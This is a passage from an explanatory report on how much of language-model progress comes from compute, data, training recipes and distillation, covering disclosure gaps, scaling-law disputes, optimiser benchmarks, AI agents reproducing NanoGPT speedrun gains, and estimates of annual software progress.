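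Compute also seems to matter less among the largest models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to the half of major developers' models that used the most compute, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that slope and the lower estimate for GPT-4.5, compute would explain about 1.3 of the 2.5, or roughly half.

Compute remained the largest contributor, at +1.5, when the analysis was repeated without the outside estimates. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP. This figure appears to count all 671 billion of the model's parameters, although only 37 billion are active for any one token. Counting only active parameters gives about 10^24.5 FLOP and reduces compute's contribution to about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. A full correction would require fitting the equation again, but this problem weakens the repeated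 analysis as evidence that compute contributed most.

The estimate of shared progress is unstable too. The period effect was already worth 7.8 times the compute by the middle of the sample, so the equation finds no further shared gain in the last nine months. Among the 122 models from major developers, shared progress over the whole period was worth only 2.2 times the compute and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among the larger half of those models, it was worth about 51 times. (These figures are calculated from the published coefficients.)

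Compute probably contributed more than any other single factor to the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, because it grew by several orders of magnitude. The data doesn't support an estimate of its share as precise as 80 to 90 per cent.

### Large differences among smaller models

Below the frontier, compute predicts performance much less well. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and 47 per cent remains unexplained after allowing for period and developer. The most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than the baseline group of small developers. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3 times, though the same parameter count may distort that estimate.

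Even models from the same company vary greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experiments, specialisation and fine-tuning may explain the gap. The regression can't show whether one large change or many small ones produced it.

Compute fell 50-fold from Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs, and the compute figure covers only the retraining. Someone who already has the larger model does get the 50-fold reduction, but the figure overstates how much Nvidia had improved at training from scratch. Many other entries have a similar history, since 770 of the models on the leaderboard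 behind the data derive from 211 base models.

### One benchmark, ending in March 2025

MMLU-Pro may favour compute over changes that improve other abilities, because many of its questions test knowledge and larger models trained on more text can store more facts. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shared progress was worth 11 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro. The efficiency gap between a developer's better and worse models was also larger, at 186 times compared with 41. Compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, with a share of about three-quarters.

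The sample also leaves out reasoning models, because Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten, including OpenAI's o1, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Reasoning models became far more common after March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction stops even earlier, in 2023, so neither study covers most of the period in which, according to Millidge, reinforcement learning with checkable answers was the most important algorithmic change.

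## Why can outsiders rarely tell which change produced a gain?

When a new model beats an old one, outsiders usually know both scores but little about how either model was trained, because developers publish few details. Developers also change many things at once. Some of the compute behind a model may have gone into a different model, and the training data may suit the tests unusually well. More disclosure would help, but it is hard to trace a gain to its cause even in nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open model with public code and logs.

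### What developers publish

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training compute, dataset and training method. The 2025 GPT-5 system card mainly covers risks and safety tests. It gives no parameter count, token count or FLOP figure, and it describes the training data only in general terms, as public internet text, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

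Some developers, including DeepSeek and Microsoft AI, state how many active parameters their models have and how many tokens they trained on, so anyone can estimate the pretraining compute. But neither company has released its training text, so outsiders can't test how much the data contributed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index had added new questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

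Missing compute figures make it hard to measure even the total effect of better training recipes. Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast software progress reduces the compute needed for pretraining, and the estimates' error bars ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

### Several changes at once

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came later and did better on most tests. If the estimate is right, more training compute can't explain the improvement. It could have come from better pretraining, better data, more reinforcement learning or more compute spent on each answer. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, while GPT-4.5 answered directly.

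Outsiders cannot tell from the scores alone how much of GPT-5's gain came from reasoning and how much from better pretraining. Suppose GPT-5 used a fifth of GPT-4.5's training compute. If reasoning is worth 10 times the pretraining compute, as the rough estimate suggests, GPT-5 would have twice GPT-4.5's effective compute even if OpenAI had not improved pretraining at all. If reasoning were instead worth 3 times the compute and better pretraining 3.3 times, the total would be almost the same. To separate the two, outsiders would need both models' scores before post-training and the compute used at each stage, which OpenAI has not published.

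Comparisons over longer periods have the same problem. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that used about the same amount of training compute and scores far higher on MMLU. From this, it estimates progress of 2 to 5 times a year. The newer model is a mixture of experts, was trained to reason and learned from different text, so the estimate reflects the combined effect of all the changes.

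When several changes are made at once, outsiders may be unable to tell which one produced a gain, even if the full recipe is public. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records the commands and results from an open contest to match GPT-2's CORE score as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. In March 2026, Karpathy replaced the training dataset FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with NVIDIA's ClimbMix. The record time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, according to nanochat's front page. He had previously tried several other datasets without success, so the new dataset probably accounts for much of the gain. But the new record also used 24 layers instead of 26, and 9.5 training tokens per parameter instead of 8.25. A cleaner test would have kept these settings fixed or tuned them separately for each dataset.

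The results were also noisy. GPT-2's CORE score is 25.65 on a 100-point scale. Karpathy ran the new recipe seven times and got scores from 25.1 to 26.8, three of them below GPT-2's. The average was 25.71, only 0.06 points above GPT-2, with a standard error of about 0.2, calculated from the seven scores. The runs therefore don't establish that the new recipe matches GPT-2. Validation loss is less noisy, but Karpathy couldn't compare it with earlier records because the validation text had changed along with the training text.

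### Compute spent on another model

Distillation makes a model look efficient because much of the work has already gone into its teacher. A compute multiplier that includes the teacher would be:

multiplier = C / (S + G + T/n)

C is the compute that ordinary training would need to reach the same performance. S is the compute for training the student, G is the compute for producing the teacher's outputs, and T is the compute for training the teacher, shared among n students.

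DistilBERT used 3 per cent of the compute that trained BERT, its teacher. A rough calculation can treat the two as equal in performance, so that C = T, and ignore G. The multiplier is then about 33 if the teacher's compute is left out. Including all of that compute for a single student gives 0.97, so there is no saving, while spreading it over ten students gives about 7.7. As with Nvidia's Minitron, the largest figure applies only to someone who already has the teacher.

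Producing synthetic text can also take more compute than training on it. For each token, running a model takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training it, so a teacher with ten times the student's parameters uses about 3.3 times as much compute to write a token as the student uses to learn from it. If the student trained only on this text, and only once, training would account for less than a quarter of the combined compute. Reusing the text or sharing it among several models would increase training's share.

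Outsiders often can't tell whether a stronger model helped train a given model. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* describes speculation that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on synthetic data from an unreleased, stronger model. Amodei, who was in a position to know, denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved in its training, but outsiders had no independent way to check.

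Building the ClimbMix dataset also took compute that nanochat's training time doesn't include. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Nemotron-CLIMB*. They had a 340-billion-parameter model rate a million texts, then trained simple classifiers to imitate its ratings. They sorted documents into 1,000 groups by meaning, discarded the weaker groups and merged the rest into about 20. To choose how much text to take from each, they tried 112 mixtures on small proxy models in three rounds, using earlier results to guide later choices.

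In the main experiments, the proxy had 350 million parameters and had already been trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that initial training took about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 500 times as much as nanochat's record run in January 2026. Nanochat benefits from this compute, but its leaderboard doesn't include it. Attributing all of it to nanochat would be unfair, because one proxy can serve many experiments and anyone can use the finished dataset.

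### Data chosen to suit the test

Diao and colleagues chose their mixture, ClimbMix, to raise scores on the PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag benchmarks. They used the validation questions for the search and separate questions for the final tests, so they did not train on the answers. But they still selected text for its effect on particular kinds of question. At least one of the three benchmarks, the ARC science questions, also counts towards CORE. Part of ClimbMix's advantage over earlier datasets may therefore come from a closer match to the leaderboard's tests.

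But the effect can be broader. Diao and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 40 billion further tokens, using either a random mixture or the mixture chosen by the search. The table shows the models' scores and the gains calculated from them.

| Test | Used in the search? | Random mixture (%) | Chosen mixture (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIQA | Yes | 74.1 | 75.8 | 1.7 |
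| ARC-Easy | Yes | 70.2 | 73.0 | 2.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 62.9 | 66.0 | 3.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | No | 37.1 | 41.0 | 3.9 |
| Winogrande | No | 60.8 | 63.3 | 2.6 |
| SIQA (social situations) | No | 42.5 | 43.4 | 0.9 |

The average gain was 2.5 points on the targeted tests and 2.4 on the untargeted ones. This is encouraging, but ARC-Challenge is closely related to ARC-Easy, and the average gain on the other two untargeted tests was only 1.7. All six tests are multiple-choice and cover science or everyday reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how well a model handles code or long documents. Targeting can also lower scores on other tests, as it did in the earlier experiment with data matched to ten benchmarks.

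Developers can also target gains at a chosen subject. When Diao and colleagues searched for a data mixture suited to social science, the model scored 5 per cent higher in that subject than with random sampling. An outsider who saw only social-science scores might mistake this for a general improvement.

Epoch AI warns that "bench maxxed" models, those tuned to do well on benchmarks, can make software progress look faster than it is. It expects the bias to be modest because models generalise to some extent, but it has no precise estimate. Outsiders can check for this tuning with new tests that developers could not have prepared for. If a model's lead mostly disappears on these tests, its training data probably suited the old ones.

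### The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

The comparison between GPT-2 and nanochat has most of these problems. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), says that OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, at $8 per chip-hour. That comes to about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat could slightly exceed GPT-2's CORE score after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 590, or roughly 2.5 each year.

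Karpathy's write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The hourly price fell by a factor of 10.7 and training time by a factor of 55. These figures don't separate the causes either, because training time depends on all four.

A count of FLOP would at least separate cheaper arithmetic from a better recipe. The nanochat run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI did not publish how long it trained GPT-2, but the model has 1.6 billion parameters, and a public imitation of its dataset has about 9 billion tokens. One pass over that much text would take:

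6 × 1.6 billion × 9 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP

The nanochat run therefore used half as much compute as a single pass by GPT-2. If GPT-2 made ten passes, a better recipe reduced the compute by a factor of 20, and cheaper arithmetic accounts for the remaining factor of about 29. The recipe's factor would be 10 with five passes and 40 with twenty. The total alone doesn't show how much of the recipe's gain came from data and how much from everything else.

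The table gives four illustrative splits. The factors in each multiply to about 590 before rounding. Cheaper arithmetic includes newer chips, lower rental prices and software that makes better use of the chips.

| Assumed passes by GPT-2 | Cheaper arithmetic | Better model recipe | Better data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 59 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 29 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 29 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 15 | 4 | 10 |

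Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. Patel and Han's experiment, which used a similar amount of compute, suggests that data plays a large role, but the NanoGPT speedrun became 31 times as fast using the same training text, which suggests a large role for the model recipe.

A run from 2024 provides a midpoint. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, Karpathy used one machine with eight H100s for 24 hours at $28 an hour. By January 2026, the same kind of machine needed 3.04 hours. If both models matched GPT-2 equally well, newer chips do not explain this 7.9-fold speedup. All four splits are consistent with that.

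A few new training runs could show which split is right. One would use GPT-2's original recipe and its original kind of text, but today's chips and software, to measure how much of the gain came from cheaper arithmetic. Reaching the same CORE score in that run should cost about $730 if the first split is right, $1,460 if the second or third is, and $2,900 if the fourth is.

Training a model with the old recipe on nanochat's text would then distinguish the second split from the third. It should cost about $146 if nanochat's recipe cut the cost by a factor of 2, and $730 if it cut it by a factor of 10. All these predictions assume that the gains multiply, which researchers could check with the reverse experiment, using nanochat's recipe on the old text. If the gains don't multiply, the credit given to each change will depend on the order in which researchers add them.

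Each version would also need its own tuned settings and several random seeds, because CORE scores vary so much. Researchers could separate the effect of new chips from that of new software by running the old training program on both old and new chips.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's 2024 report on V3 estimated the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million by multiplying 2.8 million processor-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The estimate excluded earlier research and ablation experiments. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* adds that DeepSeek did not rent the servers. Much of the public discussion nevertheless compared this estimate for one run with the billions of dollars that US companies spend in total.

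Amodei accepted the $5.6 million figure at face value but rejected that comparison. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but declined to give an exact number. He also cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. Companies use most of their chips for research and other models, so the cost of one successful training run is a poor guide to the cost of developing the model.

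He also allowed for V3's weaker performance when he argued that it was on trend. At his fourfold annual rate, a model equal to the US ones should have been 3 to 4 times cheaper by then. He judged V3 to be another factor of 2 behind on the scaling curve, so a cost about 8 times lower would have been normal. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, the actual ratio was about 4 to 9. But the annual rate and the factor of 2 are his guesses, and he leads a competing company and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. His point about what the $5.6 million covers is much firmer, because DeepSeek's own report supports it.

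Outsiders can check whether the claimed run was physically plausible. DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in the reported 2.8 million processor-hours, the chips would have to average about a third of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is reasonable for a large run. But this shows only that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. As Amodei notes, anyone can verify the model's size, but not the number of tokens.

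Even if DeepSeek's costs were verified, outsiders would still not know where the efficiency came from. Amodei credits DeepSeek mainly with better engineering, including its handling of stored keys and values and more ambitious use of mixture of experts, but he gives no multiplier for either. He takes no position on reports that DeepSeek used distillation from Western models. If it did, some of the compute behind V3 would be missing from DeepSeek's figures.

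### Why developers may not say, or know

Developers have reasons to keep their recipes secret. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4. Amodei expected both US and Chinese companies to adopt DeepSeek's published innovations quickly, which suggests that a developer can soon lose its advantage if it discloses a gain. Epoch AI also points out that easily copied efficiency gains could soon let many more people train models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help novices make biological weapons.

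These reasons are stronger for some details than for others. A working data filter or a full set of training settings would help a competitor directly. Disclosing total training compute, or whether a model learned from another model's outputs, would reveal much less about how to copy the model, and could still correct some of the largest errors in outside comparisons.

Developers may not fully know which change produced a gain either. They have the compute records, the data and the results of many small tests, but they rarely train a second large model with one component removed. Microsoft AI, for example, never confirmed why its science-heavy data mixture fell behind. Karpathy writes that even with a model that trains in three hours, ruling out an idea is very difficult and perhaps impossible, because an idea that fails once may work on a later attempt.

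## Can outsiders reproduce a frontier training recipe?

Outsiders can't rerun the recipe behind a frontier model, because its developer keeps at least the training data private. They can test the individual findings that researchers publish, but small details often make those tests unreliable. Some outsiders instead try to build a model that performs as well, which doesn't require matching the details but costs far more.

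People use the word "reproduce" for all of these aims, and missing details affect each one differently:

- Rerunning the same code on the same data. One missing file or setting can make this impossible, but the failure is usually obvious.
- Confirming a published finding in another set-up, such as a different dataset or a larger model. Undocumented details do the most damage here, because the experiment still gives an answer, and the answer alone doesn't show that a setting was wrong.
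- Matching a closed model's performance by any means. Small details matter much less, because the new developer can choose its own.

### Rerunning public code

Rerunning a training recipe works well when its code and data are public. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) reran the record-setting programs from the NanoGPT speedrun on their own machines and got almost exactly the published training times.

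Running the same code twice doesn't produce exactly the same model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which tests AI agents on a version of the speedrun, notes that repeated runs with the same random seed end with slightly different losses because graphics processors are not fully deterministic. The number of training steps a program needs also depends on the test it has to pass. One baseline qualified for the speedrun's leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test.

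### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Confirming a finding is harder. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 both described the best number of parameters, N, as a power of the compute budget, C:

N ∝ C^a

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal number of parameters grows as compute raised to the power of about 0.5, so ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 after correcting for batch size, which led them to recommend about 5.5 times the parameters for the same increase in compute.

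In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues looked for the cause by rebuilding the 2020 experiment and correcting it step by step. They did more than 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text.

| Set-up | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the original choices | 0.84 | 0.86 |
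| Output layer included in the compute count | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run's length as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| No decay, but batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned for each model size | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The output layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It makes up most of a tiny model and very little of a large one. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Tiny models therefore seemed to need less compute than they did and looked like the best choice at small compute budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

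The learning-rate warm-up lasted 3,000 steps in every run, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small models, that was longer than the ideal training run. These models had to train on extra text to get past the warm-up, which again made small models with a lot of text look best at small budgets. Porian and colleagues instead used as many warm-up tokens as the model had parameters. Batch size caused a similar problem, because a fixed batch of about half a million tokens left small models with only a few hundred updates.

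Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed a learning-rate schedule that didn't match the length of each run. Correcting the schedule lowers the loss considerably but moves *a* only from 0.60 to 0.57.

Kaplan and colleagues had published both the length of the warm-up and how they counted compute, but researchers took four years to work out how much these choices mattered. Porian and colleagues even reproduced the original result, getting nearly the same exponent with different code and data. It was still a poor guide to large models because the set-up distorted the small runs.

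The two studies that explained the discrepancy don't fully agree either. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen, simulating 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Leaving the tables that convert tokens into numbers out of the parameter count was enough to give an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, so they concluded that the counting method was the main cause. They did not identify the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues combined the counting error with the long warm-up, tuned everything else, and got a similar exponent of 0.72, so different sets of mistakes can produce about the same wrong result.

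Researchers with small budgets are the most exposed to such errors, because in a large model the output layer uses a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up is short compared with the run, and the settings need less precise tuning.

### The Chinchilla refit

Hoffmann and colleagues' paper contained a mistake of its own. One of its three methods was to fit a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit but didn't have the data. They recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. After they dropped five outliers, their formula differed from the published one mainly in its last term:

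published: loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

refitted: loss = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.35 + 2,085.4 / D^0.37

At the compute budget used to train Chinchilla, the published fit implies an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refitted version gives about 20, which is consistent with the original paper's other two methods and with the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

There were two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop before it found the best values. They had also rounded 0.2849, the figure given in comments in the paper's source file, to 0.28 in the text, which inflates the last term by about 13 per cent for a run of 100 billion tokens. The narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, was one warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues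 calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

The mistake affected a later estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens gave a gain equivalent to 3.7 times the compute. With the refitted constants, the estimate falls to about 2.4 times. Chinchilla's main advice, to increase parameters and tokens together, has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed this advice.

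In this case, a table of results and a line of fitting code were missing. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many also leave out details needed to replicate their results.

### Two rankings of the same optimisers

In September 2025, two groups published large optimiser benchmarks with different winners. Matrix-based methods such as Muon and SOAP performed best in Wen and colleagues' benchmark. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) and got the best results from AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of the gradients, and MARS adjusts the gradients to make them less noisy.

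Both groups released their code, so readers can see how the experiments differed.

| | Benchmark led by Muon and SOAP | Benchmark led by AdEMAMix and MARS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size for the smallest models (tokens) | 400,000 or more | 16,000 to 262,000 |
| Learning rate for larger models | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Length of each training passage (tokens) | 4,096 | 512 |
| Training text | Filtered web text, code and mathematics | FineWeb |

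After an initial investigation, Wen and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to batch size. AdEMAMix and MARS both reduce gradient noise, so they should have an advantage with small batches. Each group chose its batch size partly because of its hardware. For the larger models, where the batch sizes were closer, Wen and colleagues pointed to the other group's lower learning rates. For some optimisers, that group had taken the learning rate from smaller models without tuning it further.

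Batch size can't explain all of the disagreement, because larger batches helped MARS. In the tests by Semenov and colleagues, it did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, rose to second place at 262,000 and was still one of the two best at 1 million. Differences in tuning are the most likely other cause, but the groups also used different text and passage lengths. Running both sets of optimisers at the same batch sizes, with equally thorough tuning, would show how much each difference matters.

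Batch size can change how optimisers rank. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimisers at every batch size they tested. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch. At 2 million, Shampoo, an older matrix-based method, was best and SOAP came third. The study didn't include AdEMAMix or MARS, and it shares an author with the benchmark it seems to support.

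Dang and colleagues also found that outsiders can't reliably convert a recipe to suit their own chips. They tried 216 rules for carrying the settings of Muon and AdamW over to larger batches when training a language model, and 648 when training an image classifier. The best rule differed between the two tasks. For the language model, once batches reached 1 million tokens, two rules derived from theory did worse than leaving the settings unchanged.

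### What fully open projects release

A usable recipe includes details that a summary could easily leave out. For example, Khona and colleagues found that training went better in NVIDIA's large runs when AdamW, rather than Muon, updated one small group of weights in the Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek let anyone download the finished model but not the data. Fully open projects publish the data and code as well. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, trained on AMD chips. Its developers released checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, along with the settings, data mixtures, training code and evaluation methods. The Swiss project described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released its training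 and evaluation code, checkpoints from the post-training stages, and every training dataset in a fixed version.

Checkpoints from each training stage are especially useful to outsiders. A university group that can't afford to pretrain a model can start from one, change one thing and measure the effect.

These releases include failed experiments less often, and the Instella-MoE list includes none. Wen and colleagues did publish their training logs through Marin, an open model project at Stanford, and showed how the loss changed with each setting, so readers can see which values worked less well. With records like these, other researchers can avoid repeating failures and see how much searching went into a reported gain.

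In their developers' own tests, the best fully open models come close to open-weight models of similar size. Ai2 reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that its 32-billion-parameter base model did better overall than Marin 32B and the larger Apertus 70B. The Olmo model was within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code, and a few points behind the best of them on multiple-choice questions. The Instella-MoE developers say their model matches or beats open-weight models with a similar number of active parameters.

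These comparisons don't measure the gap with closed frontier models. Closed developers rarely release their base models, and their finished products also differ in post-training and compute.

### Can AI agents reproduce known improvements?

If AI agents could turn a description of a training improvement into working code, reproduction would become much cheaper. Zhao and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, tested this with 19 improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun. For each one, they gave an agent the program behind the previous record and asked it to match the next. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

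share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time)

For example, record 3 cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, so an agent that reached 28.15 minutes would have recovered half the gain.

Agents got either no hint or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a description in words, and a short imitation of a research paper. The researchers tried four language models with five search methods, in 6,840 runs of about ten hours each. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent of the gains on average. The best result, 46 per cent, came from OpenAI's o3-mini with all three hints. The best results for DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 41, 34 and 26 per cent.

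With pseudocode alone, o3-mini recovered 40 to 43 per cent, and with the imitation paper alone, 12 to 25 per cent. A description of the kind researchers normally publish was therefore much less useful than an outline of the code.

Errors also built up. When o3-mini had to continue from its own code instead of the official record, it recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. The models' true abilities may have been even lower, because their training data could have included some of the records.

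Newer models do much better on a related task. In Prime Intellect's test, agents based on 18 models tried to reduce the number of training steps, mainly by changing the optimiser and its settings, without hints or internet access. They started from 3,290 steps. The best human result was 2,600, a claimed record that the contest had not yet accepted. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which is 82 per cent of the way from the starting point to the human result. Claude Opus 5 got 54 per cent of the way, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 got 52 per cent.

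The two tests aren't directly comparable. Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days, and after the first 24 hours it had closed only about 41 per cent of the gap. It could also use any method to close one large gap, whereas the 2025 agents had to match 19 separate improvements. According to Prime Intellect, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the ingredients that worked resembled published ones. That limits the agents' use for original research but not for reproduction. The best agents can evidently rebuild much of what is already known about a small training recipe without being told which parts to use.

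AI systems have also lowered the official speedrun record. *Aster* (2026) reports that one system cut it from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mostly by refining low-level code that runs on the graphics processors.

Agents still often mistake luck for progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight earlier agent runs on the speedrun. The agents built on 91 per cent of the results they took for improvements, but only 16 per cent of those results really beat the run's previous best. In Prime Intellect's test, the stronger models repeated borderline results with three seeds. After adding a change, they also retested earlier changes and removed those that no longer helped.

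### Does exact reproduction matter?

Exact reproduction may not matter for predicting who will have a capability and when, because rivals can often reach the same level by another route. According to Amodei, DeepSeek's V3 came close to US models that were only 7 to 10 months older. Small training choices can also be interchangeable. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, Muon, SOAP and Kron ended long runs with similar losses, so a developer that didn't know which of them a competitor used could have picked any of the three with little effect on the final loss.

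This is a good argument against expecting secrecy to protect a lead for long. But a rival that catches up may have relied on the leader's published ideas or trained on its model's outputs. In that case, its success doesn't show that it could have caught up alone, or that it could keep up if the leader stopped publishing and restricted access to the model.

A developer also can't detect a mistake it shares with a competitor by matching the competitor's scores. According to Porian and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. The developers of those models could keep pace with one another while all of them devoted too much compute to parameters and too little to text. Hoffmann and colleagues had to test the scaling law to expose the problem.

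## What can be tracked when recipes are secret?

Outsiders who can't see a model's recipe still know its release date and public test scores, and they can often estimate its training compute. Researchers have used these to estimate the rate of software progress, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Their central estimates range from about 3 to 16, with much wider error bars. The uncertainty matters for laws that regulate models above a training compute limit, because a model below the limit may soon do what only a model above it can do today.

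### Following the least compute that reaches a score

One method is to choose a score and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. Researchers take the models in order of release, keep each one that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to the logarithm of compute against time. If a score first took 10^25 FLOP and 18 months later a model reached it with 10^24 FLOP, the compute required fell by a factor of about 4.6 per year.

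In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) applied this method to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher took the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and most of the compute figures from Epoch AI. Scher fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The table shows six of the twelve results.

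| Index score reached | Models on the line | Period covered | Annual fall in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 times |

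The median of the twelve rates is 16. An average that gives more weight to scores with more data is about 60, partly because of the extreme result at a score of 45. Taking other evidence into account, Scher guesses an overall rate of 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a similar result. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. If that pace held for a year, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold. However, the newer model reasons before it answers, so it saves training compute partly by using more compute for each answer.

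Scher calls this kind of gain, which includes distillation from stronger models, catch-up progress. Progress at the frontier, meaning how much further a leading developer can get with the same compute, may be slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used much the same method as a cross-check on their main estimate. Their ten rates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered the method unreliable. The choice of target score can also bias the result. In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI found that software progress looks small when the target is easy, because older methods can soon reach it with more compute, and large when the target is hard, because they might need almost unlimited compute.

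### Fitting capability to compute and date

The other method uses a formula to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better software. Ho and colleagues use:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

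To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation had four models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, so differences in software should not affect the slope. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by about 0.297 a year, which gives:

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study with the same first author, instead assumed that software improves steadily over time. It found a rate of about 3 for pretraining.

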